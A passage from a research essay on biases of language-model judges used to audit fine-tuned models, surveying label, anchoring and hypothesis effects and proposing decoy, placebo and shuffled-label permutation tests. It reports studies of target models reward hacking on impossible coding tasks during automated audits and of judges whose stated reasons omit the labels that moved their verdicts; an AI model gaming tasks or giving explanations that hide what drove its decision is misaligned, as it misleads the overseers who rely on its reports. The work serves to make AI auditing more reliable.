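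GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it had the recent date and in 42% when it had the old one, a shift of 30 points. Gemini shifted by 16 points. On stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini by 4. Source labels, by contrast, had a larger effect on stories than on explanations. Swapping "human author" and "large language model" shifted the two judges' choices by 16 and 22 points on stories, and by 4 and 6 on explanations. Claiming expertise increased the effect, at least for GPT-4o on explanations, where "a human expert in the field" gained 18 points over "an unknown source" and "human author" gained 7.

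These are net figures, in which verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out, so a shift of 30 points means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The shift also combines the gain from one label with the loss from the other, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o favoured 2025 or marked down 1950. Averaged over the two runs, the explanation dated 2025 had a win rate of 65%, compared with the 50% expected from a judge unaffected by the dates.

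Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the experiment with six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some of the shifts were far larger. For the stories, in percentage points:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
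| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Qwen's 74 points mean that a story won 87% of its comparisons when the prompt attributed it to an educated author. Gender labels produced shifts between about −6 and +4 points, with no consistent direction. This is roughly how much results from 100 pairs can move without any real preference, so the smallest shifts in either study probably deserve little weight.

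Across all labels and judges, the shifts averaged 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on labels when the criteria are open-ended. That is a guess, since it rests on only two datasets, but describing what is odd about a model is closer to judging a story than to checking a fact.

Germani and Spitale reported a larger effect in *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, 2025). Agreement in that study fell from 95% to 15% when identical text was attributed to different sources, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). One pair of figures doesn't show how typical such a drop is, so the swapped-label experiments are a better guide to the usual size of the effect.

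In a study of learned traits, a label such as "fine-tuned" would usually be an accurate hint. But the researcher wants to learn whether the two models' answers differ, and the labels give the judge a reason to treat the answers differently even if they are alike.

This makes condition labels more harmful than a suspected trait named in every prompt. If the prompt says "We believe this model loves owls" for the student and the control alike, false reports rise for both, and the control reveals the problem. Condition labels can raise reports for the student and lower them for the control. Take the earlier example in which apparent owlishness varies around 1 in owl students and around 0 in controls, so that the sensitivity $d'$ is 1. Suppose the judge sets its threshold at 0 for anything labelled "fine-tuned" and at 1 for anything labelled "control". It will report owls in 84% of students and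 16% of controls, and the researcher will calculate

$$d'=z(0.84)-z(0.16)\approx 2$$

which is twice the true value. If the training transmitted nothing, so that both groups vary around 0, the judge will still report owls in 50% of students and 16% of controls. The calculated sensitivity is then about 1, although the answers contain no difference at all. The control comparison, which normally protects against a suggestible judge, has turned the judge's expectation into an apparent finding.

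An agent that can question both models has the same information if it knows which is which. Minder and colleagues' agent, for instance, could prompt both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

### Explanations that leave the label out

In *The Silent Judge*, reading the judges' explanations would not have revealed any such effects. Both judges gave a short reason for every verdict, but none of the reasons mentioned a label. The judges cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

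Marioriyad and colleagues found some exceptions, but these make explanations look even less useful as a check. A selection of their results for the factual explanations:

| Judge | Label | Verdict shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
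| Qwen3 235B | ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

The date shifted Llama's verdicts by 37 points, but its reasons never mentioned it. Almost half of Qwen's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, which hardly affected its verdicts. Discarding every verdict whose reasons named a label would have removed many that the label hadn't affected and kept all of GPT-4o's and Llama's.

How often a judge mentioned a label also depended on what it was judging. Qwen mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons when judging explanations but in only 13% when judging stories, although the education label moved its verdicts on stories by 74 points. Source labels, the type of label closest to "fine-tuned model", appeared in at most 2% of any judge's reasons.

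The word "admits" in the paper's title suggests concealment, but the experiment doesn't show that. The prompt asked the judge to choose an answer first and then briefly explain why it was better. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, and this request invites remarks about the answer. The judge may be producing a plausible justification for a choice it has already made.

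A describer that reads the heading "fine-tuned model" above the owl student's answers would probably quote a remark about night hunting without mentioning that the heading made the remark seem significant. Haklay and colleagues saw something similar when their agent recognised a published circuit and never said so.

### Earlier verdicts

An earlier verdict, such as "a previous auditor found owls", can get into a judge's prompt in ordinary ways. A second judge may receive the first one's report to check, or a researcher may ask for a fresh opinion in a conversation that still contains the old one. Automated pipelines sometimes store a score with each answer and pass both to the next judge.

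Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how stored scores affect judges. They had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored these fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. Another added that the answer was a revision, and a third also gave the attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the answer, but nothing in the prompt showed this.

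With 100 calls for each combination of judge, task, version and one of four temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is), the experiment came to 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score. This is how the full set of additions changed the results compared with the plain prompt:

| Judge | Average score | Share of answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
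| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

For the first seven, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, though only just for Gemma and the larger Llama. Llama 3.1 8B shows no effect. Susceptibility didn't follow size or general ability, since one of the most capable judges had the largest shift in points. It did vary by task, with an average shift of only −0.05 for code review but between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds. The 192,000 calls make each average precise, but they all concern the same 20 answers, so the intervals rightly treat the 20 tasks as the sample.

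"Anchoring" usually means that an estimate moves towards a number seen beforehand, as when people guess higher after seeing a high random number. Some of the effect of showing a judge a previous score may have a different cause. On a creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 on average with the plain prompt, 4.80 when told that the answer was a revision and 4.36 when it also saw a previous score. The probability of the digit "4" rose from 7% to almost 100%, and a previous score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded more to learning that an earlier judge had failed the answer than to the number itself. On a summarising task, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the prompt with the score also added the attempt number.

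Every previous score was a failing one, so the experiment shows that a bad earlier verdict (which corresponds to "a previous auditor found nothing") can lower a score. It doesn't test whether a good verdict raises a score.

The classification data come closer to "found owls". Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a commercial system that checks whether marketing messages comply with its rules. People had sorted each message into one of three categories, and an older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, the share of these messages that GPT-4.1 corrected fell from 21.6% to 11.3%, and the share to which it gave the same wrong label rose from 65.8% to 81.5%.

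For each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without the label, it now gave 17 (10.2%) the wrong label supplied. A few of these verdicts might have changed anyway if the judge had been run again without the label. The overall share of verdicts that matched the wrong label, which accounts for changes in both directions, rose by 7.3 percentage points.

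The supplied label was wrong every time, so these figures don't measure how much a correct label helps. A judge would often do better by following a reliable earlier auditor, but a researcher who then treated the judge's verdict on the owls as an independent second opinion would be counting the first auditor's report twice.

Hiding the report doesn't make two judges independent either. GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistakes 65.8% of the time without seeing them, presumably because the same messages confused both. Similarly, two describers would agree if both associated subliminal learning with owls. An earlier verdict that is already in the prompt is also hard to neutralise. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a warning to disregard it and step-by-step analysis on one scoring task, and neither reduced the shift.

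### Stated hypotheses

"We expect transfer" suggests to the judge that there is probably something to find, but doesn't name a trait. A stated base rate gives a similar cue, and Laubrock's models shifted their criterion when told that most texts came from an AI. A describer given this cue would probably answer "none" less often, but the extra reports could name cats, politeness or anything else. A researcher who counted only mentions of owls might see almost no cue effect even if the describer invented traits for half of the control models, so she would also have to count the "none" answers.

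An expectation can also affect the questions, before any judging takes place. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues studied this in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) using Petri, a tool for automated audits. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer system, a target model responds, and judge models score the transcript from 1 to 10 for a given behaviour. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and three other models acted as judges. Each pairing of auditor and target had about 20 audits per condition.

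One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible coding task. In one condition, the auditor could read transcripts of the target working on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark for this behaviour, along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. Average scores rose in all four pairings, from 1.7 to 6.1 in one and from 4.8 to 9.1 in another.

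To test whether the auditors had learned the target's weaknesses from its past behaviour, Slater and colleagues ran the audits again with the abstract and no transcripts. The abstract, which described what other researchers had tested, produced most of the rise on its own. Transcripts of the target's past behaviour seemed to add a little, mainly when the target was Grok.

The abstract went to the auditor, which then held different conversations, so the judges were scoring different evidence. The result therefore shouldn't be read as judges seeing what they expected. The target may well have cheated more because the auditor had learned how to set up a task that invites cheating. Judges didn't score the same transcripts with and without the abstract, so the study can't show how a hypothesis affects the way judges read the same evidence.

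Auditors in every condition received a description of the behaviour they were meant to elicit, so the abstract did not introduce the hypothesis. The abstract added detail, probably including ideas for eliciting that behaviour.

The same transcripts and abstract no longer raised scores under the same judges when used with five instructions from another research group that described reward hacking in different terms. There was also no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. Context that suggested no result could change scores as much. When the auditor received an unrelated open-source codebase as inspiration for a realistic scenario, average reward-hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.

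For the owl student, this kind of influence would matter whenever an investigator chooses its own questions, as in AuditBench. An investigator told to expect an animal preference will ask about animals early on. This is efficient if the student loves owls. But a student that doesn't may still say yes to a leading question such as "You're fond of owls, aren't you?", and the transcript will then show it claiming to like them. A judge that hasn't been told the hypothesis will read that transcript correctly and report owls. Withholding the hypothesis from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the investigator's expectation has already affected the transcript. An investigator that hasn't been told which model is the control would probably get the same yes from the control model.

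### Judges of 2024 and 2026

Most of the label experiments used models that are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) offer a more current comparison in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They reran tests from CALM, a benchmark of biases in judge models that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. CALM takes pairs of answers, one known to be better, changes one thing that shouldn't matter, and checks whether the verdict changes. The rerun covered nine of CALM's twelve biases. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as the 2024 judges, and five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

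Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the identical prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract that rate:

$$E=\text{share changed with the cue}-\text{share changed on a plain repeat}$$

They call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% interval for $E$ lies above 5 verdicts in 100. Unlike the net shifts in the swapped-label studies, $E$ counts changes in both directions, so it can be much larger. For example, putting a famous model's name on the worse answer and a weaker model's name on the better one changed 10 more in every 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts than chance would, but the worse answer gained only about 1 point overall.

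Some older faults have nearly disappeared in newer judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two 2024 judges, but at most 6% for the 2026 judges. Newer judges also react little to model names, notes about an assistant's identity, or the claim that most people prefer the worse answer. None of these cues produced an effect that counts as a bias in any of the five judges.

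Averaged over all the tests, though, the median judge of 2026 still changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. The newer judges now react to different things, and often in the opposite direction. This table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often a judge chose the answer that the cue was attached to or favoured:

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median judge of 2026 |
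|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation in the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −22 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | +6 | −14 | −36 |
| Padding in the better answer | +9 | −4 | −12 |
| Emotional tone in the better answer | −16 | −61 | −68 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | +17 | 0 | +7 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Invented citations, padding and emotional tone now make judge models less likely to favor an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations and padding, which is consistent with the older literature. Emotional tone already counted against an answer in 2024 and counts against it more now.

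A judge can look biased or skilful depending on which answer the experimenter puts such a cue in. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer contained an invented citation, and fell to 31% when the better answer did. In both cases the judges favoured the answer without the citation. CALM's examples put citations in the worse answer, so a judge that distrusts citations appears to have improved.

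The judges' distrust may sometimes be justified. One of the invented quotations, for example, attributes to Nelson Mandela a remark about the last step in a young bird's development. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are too suspicious. GPT-4-Turbo's emotional rewrites may also have made good answers less clear.

Citations, padding and tone are parts of the answer itself, so for the owl student they would be evidence rather than cues. The additions that do count as cues, such as names and claimed majorities, are the ones that now have little effect. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that current judges ignore labels or earlier verdicts, because the tests didn't include dates, training conditions or an auditor's report. An anonymous majority is also a rather weak authority, and Shapira and colleagues found that models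 follow a suggestion more often when its source seems reliable. The prompt also told the judges not to favour particular names, although the 2024 judges had the same instruction.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. It wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy before choosing the better answer. Yet across the whole majority test, the model moved 8 points towards the answer the majority supposedly favoured, so a model that can explicitly reject a cue may still follow it at other times.

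Lukassen and colleagues were mainly interested in typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These models are far cheaper to run than ordinary judges and would suit a matcher that has to make thousands of yes/no decisions, but they were more susceptible to cues outside the answers. A claimed majority biased five of the eight tested. Two of those five, Perplexity Decider and Clef, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B, the language model they are built on. The study does not establish which part of the conversion caused the difference.

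Cues mostly change verdicts that were close calls. In most of the tests, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, but only 3% of those given with more than 0.9. Emotional tone, and a citation in the better answer, overturned confident verdicts too. A student that names owls slightly more often than the control is a close call almost by definition, so an irrelevant heading could matter more there than these averages suggest. Cues can also affect a judge without changing its verdict. When the prompt claimed a majority, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts while the verdict stayed the same.

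### What happens inside the judge

A judge's activations may show that a label changed its verdict even when its explanation doesn't mention the label. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. The models scored the same answers with and without additions such as the prefix "GPT-4:" or a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. For each kind of addition, the resulting differences in activations lay mostly along a few directions.

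Xu and colleagues then took one such direction $v$ and added a multiple of it to the judge's activation $h$ at a single layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

With a positive $\alpha$ and no cue in the prompt, the judge scored as if the cue were there. With a negative $\alpha$ and the cue present, the score returned to roughly its level without the cue. Random directions of the same length moved scores about a tenth as much, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

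This shows that the direction is enough to shift a score, but Xu and colleagues say it doesn't show that cues normally work through that direction. They also estimated the directions from answers whose scores had moved by at least two points on a ten-point scale, so the finding describes strong reactions rather than typical ones.

It is unclear where in the network the influence arises. Xu and colleagues intervened in the middle and later layers, where activations with and without a cue were easiest to tell apart. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues that places anchoring in early layers. These findings may be compatible, since Huang and colleagues studied numerical estimates, and a difference that begins early can become easier to detect in later layers. The steering results also don't show whether a cue changes how the judge reads the answer or only makes it more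 likely to give a low score, because either could produce the kind of direction in the activations that steering uses.

The activations did help predict which judgments would go wrong. On three held-out benchmarks, a predictor that used them ranked a random pair of degraded and fair judgments correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for one that used only the text. A researcher with an open-weight judge could use such a predictor to flag verdicts for review, but would first need examples of the bias to train it on. For a label such as "fine-tuned model", the researcher would have to produce those examples by scoring the same answers with and without the label.

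## Measuring the bias with swapped cues and shuffled labels

Scoring the same answers with and without a label shows that the label matters, but not why. If a describer reports owls more often after reading "We believe that this model loves owls", it may be repeating the word "owls", or it may report more of everything because somebody seems to expect a finding. A researcher can separate these explanations by varying the cue while keeping the answers the same. She can also keep the descriptions and shuffle the traits she compares them with, which tests whether the descriptions are related to the models they describe.

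### Five versions of one prompt

Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare pairs of summaries under five conditions. In most of their experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, so there was little reason to prefer either. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels nevertheless attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarising program. The table pairs each condition with a version for the owl student, using a love of dolphins as the *decoy trait*, a plausible trait the student was not given.

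| Condition | Summaries | Owl student |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | The 200 answers, with no trait named |
| True label | Summary 1 "language model", Summary 2 "traditional" | "We believe that this model loves owls." |
| Flipped label | The two labels change places | "We believe that this model loves dolphins." |
| Placebo label | A credible badge that carries no information | "A colleague has checked that this file is complete." |
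| Flipped, then corrected | Flipped labels, a verdict, then the true labels | The describer hears "dolphins", writes its description, and then learns that the suspected trait was owls |

A judge that ignores all of this is cue-invariant. Let $X$ be the evidence, $C$ the cue, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation, and let $\phi$ be anything measurable about an explanation, such as which answers it quotes. Cue invariance requires

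$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

### How the verdicts moved

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each compared 1,000 pairs per condition. With the plain prompt they never called a tie in the blind, true, flipped or placebo condition, so one number describes each result. This is how often they preferred Summary 1:

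| Judge | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

All five judges chose Summary 1 more often with the labels swapped than with no labels. If they favoured text labelled as a language model's, the swap should have pushed them towards Summary 2. The "blind" and "true" columns alone are misleading because they suggest such a preference, of about 42 points on average.

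The mere presence of labels seems to have made the judges prefer Summary 1, regardless of which label went where. The paper instead says in one place that the judges followed the misleading labels in the flipped condition, and in another that they resisted them. Averaging the true and flipped conditions cancels the effect of which label went where, and that average is 29 to 49 points above the blind figure. Half the difference between the two conditions is the part that followed the labels, which is 10 points for Gemma, 5 for Llama and zero for the others. (Mistral and Zephyr had already reached 100%, which may hide some label-following.) A placebo badge without information also moved four of the judges toward Summary 1, by 21 to 45 points, but it moved Qwen 23 points the other way. It is also possible that the flipped prompts didn't exchange the labels as intended, because the paper says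 that the identification of the candidates stayed fixed.

The results cover only small judges on one task, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, though sampling error on 1,000 verdicts is only about 3 points. A forced choice between near-equal texts also lets a cue have its largest possible effect. Tests of the owl student need the decoy and placebo versions. Without them, we couldn't tell whether a describer that reports owls more often when the prompt names them is simply reporting more animals whenever the prompt contains an extra sentence.

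Tapwal and colleagues also gave two copies of the *same* summary different labels, and the judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. This is reassuring but weak evidence of cue invariance, because a judge can see that the two texts are identical. A researcher who puts the same owl answers into one prompt twice, under the headings "fine-tuned" and "control", would probably find no bias for the same reason, so separate prompts would be a better test.

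### Corrections and explanations

When the judges gave a verdict under flipped labels and were then told the true ones, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Label-following doesn't explain Mistral's changes, because its initial verdict was always Summary 1, whether it was given flipped or true labels. After the correction, it abandoned Summary 1 in 76% of cases. More likely, it treated the correction as a sign that its answer was wrong.

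A describer that switches from dolphins to owls after a correction may be following the latest message rather than re-examining the answers. To check, the researcher can correct half of the runs in the opposite direction, from owls to dolphins. If the describer switches equally often in both directions, it is following the latest message.

The measurements of explanations are harder to use. Tapwal and colleagues report that when the verdict stayed the same, explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). They define drift as $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, so a drift of 0.78, the middle of that range, would need a similarity of about −0.56. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much more similar than that. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed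 by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

A second measure is whether the explanation resembles a description of the favoured label more than one of the other label. About 43% of Mistral's explanations did, compared with 25–35% of Llama's and at most 10% of the other models'. Random wording would give about 50%, so these figures don't show that the explanations leaned towards the labels. For the owl student, a simpler $\phi$ would be enough, such as the share of quoted answers that mention birds. If naming owls raises that share while the verdict stays the same, the cue has changed which answers the describer uses as support.

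### Choosing decoys and placebos

Larger judges seem to react less to empty notes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that decided whether an AI agent had succeeded and could first inspect the files and databases it had worked on. A false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a run contained. Telling the judge in a note that the errors were there had a much larger effect than asking it to check for them. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length. These judges assessed finished work, not learned traits, but the placebo is worth copying because without one, the effect of the claim can't be separated from the effect of a longer prompt.

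Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict of three runs without the note, then of three runs with a note contradicting that verdict, and attributed any change to the note. This slightly overstates the note's effect. A judge that is right in 80% of single runs has a correct majority about 90% of the time, so about 10% of its correct verdicts would flip on a repeat without the note. A note containing a hedged remark from someone who had only skimmed the run also flipped about 10%. Some of that may be ordinary variation, and a second set of runs without the note would show how much.

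The decoy should be as familiar as the true trait, and the researcher has to know how often the describer mentions it unprompted. Eagles would be a poor decoy for owls, since "fond of birds of prey" would count as a match for either. The fairest arrangement uses two students, one trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers and one on a dolphin-loving teacher's, with each trait serving as the decoy for the other student. Then a describer that tends to mention dolphins whichever student it describes can't distort the comparison.

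Counting how often the describer reports the decoy can still miss a strong effect. Xu and Gao (2026) found this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which tested judges that locate an agent's mistake. In 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. To test whether judges used this cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the mistake, which moved the cue to the end without moving the mistake. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's own answers lost between 31 and 99 points, so they had depended heavily on the cue.

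Yet at most 8.4% of those fine-tuned judges' answers moved to the cue's new position, and most of the wrong answers were at other positions. Similarly, a describer told about dolphins might report "a fondness for nature" instead of dolphins or owls. The researcher should therefore count the owl reports that disappear as well as the dolphin reports that appear. Xu and Gao also made a control edit that left the cue in place, adding a stock sentence to every step before the mistake. It did not lower the fine-tuned judges' accuracy.

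### A two-by-two example

Changing the cue says nothing about how much the training contributed. For that, the researcher also needs control models. Suppose that a judge gives one verdict on each model with owls named in the prompt and one without. These numbers are invented:

| Share of models reported as owl-loving | Owls named | Owls not named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
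| Control models | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| Difference | 45 points | 45 points | |

Naming owls in the prompt adds 30 points whether or not the model went through the training, and the training adds 45 points with or without that cue. A researcher who named owls only when judging trained models would compare 80% with 5% and attribute all 75 points to the training, even though 30 of them came from the cue.

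It is tempting to conclude that the cue did no harm to the comparison, since the gap is 45 points either way. But an "owls" verdict is 10 times as likely for a trained model as for a control when the prompt doesn't name owls (50% against 5%), and only 2.3 times as likely when it does (80% against 35%). Sensitivity falls too:

$$z(0.50)-z(0.05)\approx 1.64,\qquad z(0.80)-z(0.35)\approx 1.23$$

If the cue had only lowered the judge's threshold and left sensitivity at 1.64, hits would have risen from 50% to about 90% as false alarms rose from 5% to 35%. The cue effect would then be about 40 points in trained models and 30 in controls. Someone looking only at percentages might take the extra 10 points as proof that the cue helped the judge read the evidence, even though its sensitivity had not changed. So the comparison of cue effects should use $z$ values as well as percentages.

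The design also needs a fair number of models. With 20 trained models and 20 controls, the difference between the two cue effects has a margin of error of about 36 points if we treat the four cells as independent. A sample of that size can detect a large cue effect, but it can't establish whether the effect is larger in trained models than in controls.

### The shuffled-label check

Swapped cues measure how suggestible a judge is. A researcher with finished descriptions may have a more basic question, whether they fit the models they describe any better than they fit other models. The shuffled-label check answers it with students of several different teachers, say one each for owls, cats, wolves and dolphins:

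1. Ask every student the same questions and give each set of answers a random code.
2. Have the describer write a description of each set, with no trait, list or condition in the prompt.
3. Have the matcher score every description against every trait, in separate calls, without saying which pairing is correct.
4. Add up the scores for the correct pairings.
5. Reassign the traits to the descriptions at random, add up the scores for those pairings, and repeat many times.
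6. Calculate how often a random reassignment does at least as well as the correct one.

The fifth step needs no further calls to any model, because the scores are already in the table. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of description $i$ against trait $j$, a reassignment $\pi$ has the total

$$T(\pi)=\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The matcher's score should change when the trait does, because the trait is part of the question. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about judges that check whether two records refer to the same thing. Changing a visible label moved scores by more than 2 points in 53–99% of pairs, but the paper doesn't treat this as proof of bias, because a judge that checks a label has to respond to it.

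Here is an invented table of scores from 1 to 5:

| Description of | Owls | Cats | Wolves | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl student | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat student | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf student | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dolphin student | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct pairings add up to 14. A random reassignment gets 7.5 on average, and the best of the other 23 gets 11.

To turn this into a p-value, suppose that the researcher draws $m$ reassignments at random and $b$ of them score at least as high as the correct one. The p-value is

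$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The added 1 counts the correct pairing. If the descriptions have nothing to do with the traits, the correct pairing is one of the arrangements that could have come up by chance, so it belongs in the count. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that if you leave it out and use $b/m$, a test with 20 random draws and a 5% threshold gives a false positive 9.5% of the time. The test can also return a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of arrangements can justify.

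According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact if the drawn arrangements all differ from each other and from the correct one. Random draws usually allow repeats, in which case the formula is conservative and gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary. Matchers often give tied scores, so a reassignment whose total equals the correct arrangement's total should count towards $b$.

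The check would also suit AuditBench. Without running any new audits, Sheshadri and colleagues could also score each investigator's ten predictions against the other 13 behaviours, to see how often they are scored as matching a behaviour the model wasn't trained to have.

### How small the p-value can get

Four descriptions and four traits allow only $4!=24$ pairings, including the correct one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. The invented table reaches this minimum, but if one other pairing had scored 14, p would have been 0.083. With four models, the check gives a result below 0.05 only if the correct pairing beats every alternative. Five traits lower the minimum to 0.008 and six lower it to 0.0014, so adding a fifth student would help much more than collecting another thousand descriptions of the first four.

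Shuffling conditions instead of traits has a similar limit. Suppose that four students of an owl-loving teacher and four controls each get a verdict on owls. There are

$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

ways to choose which four count as trained, so p can't fall below 0.014. It gets that low only if the judge reports owls in all four students and no controls. If it misses one student, 5 of the 70 splits do as well as the real one, and p rises to 0.071. Phipson and Smyth add that a two-sided test with equal groups has half as many distinct results, because exchanging the groups leaves the size of the difference unchanged. A researcher who would also have reported *fewer* owls among the students as a finding has only 35 distinct results, and a minimum of 0.029.

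A p-value above 0.05 from so few models is weak evidence that the judge failed. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the average score for correct pairings should appear beside the average for wrong ones.

### A real table of secret words

For their 20 copies with secret words, Blasi Núñez and colleagues published the kind of table this check needs. Each row is a copy, each column is a secret word, and each cell gives the share of that copy's verbalisations that name the word. They made one table for each of four base models. Their verbaliser is a natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe activations in words by being scored on how well a second model can rebuild them from the description.

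Most of the high figures lie on the diagonal, where each copy is paired with its own word. The main exceptions are the generic words "book" and "song". For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the verbalisations of copies that were hiding a different word.

Shuffling corrects for generic words. Every reassignment uses each column exactly once, so a word that appears equally often for all copies adds the same amount to every total and doesn't favor the correct pairing. The same is true when a describer answers "owls" about every student. With 20 copies there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ pairings, too many to test, but 9,999 random ones would allow a p-value as low as 0.0001.

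The table also shows which words the verbaliser confuses, which can't be seen from a single p-value. Before further training on secret words, the Qwen verbaliser mentioned "leaf" in about 5% of verbalisations for every test copy. After the training it stopped doing so, but it began naming "snow" for several copies that hid other words, in up to 12.6% of cases. The untrained verbaliser for Gemma 3 12B sometimes confused "flag" with "blue" (6.1%), but not after training.

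### Similar traits

A judge can confuse similar traits, and the p-value then depends largely on which traits were chosen. Suppose the four teachers loved owls, eagles, cats and dogs, and the describer can only tell birds from mammals. Swapping owls with eagles leaves the total score unchanged, as does swapping cats with dogs. Four of the 24 pairings therefore tie for the highest score, and p is 0.17, even though the describer learned something about every student.

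With more traits, the same limited ability can look impressive. If there are four birds and four mammals, $4!\times4!=576$ of the $8!=40{,}320$ pairings tie for first place, so p is 0.014. The researcher may then conclude that the judge recognises a love of owls, when it recognises only a love of some bird. Shuffling owls only with other birds would test the narrower claim.

The result of a shuffled-label check depends on the alternatives, so the write-up should list them. A description such as "warm towards animals" would easily beat the alternatives if the other students had learned to give risky financial advice or to flatter users, but it would do no better than chance if all four students had learned to love animals.

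### Repeated samples are not extra models

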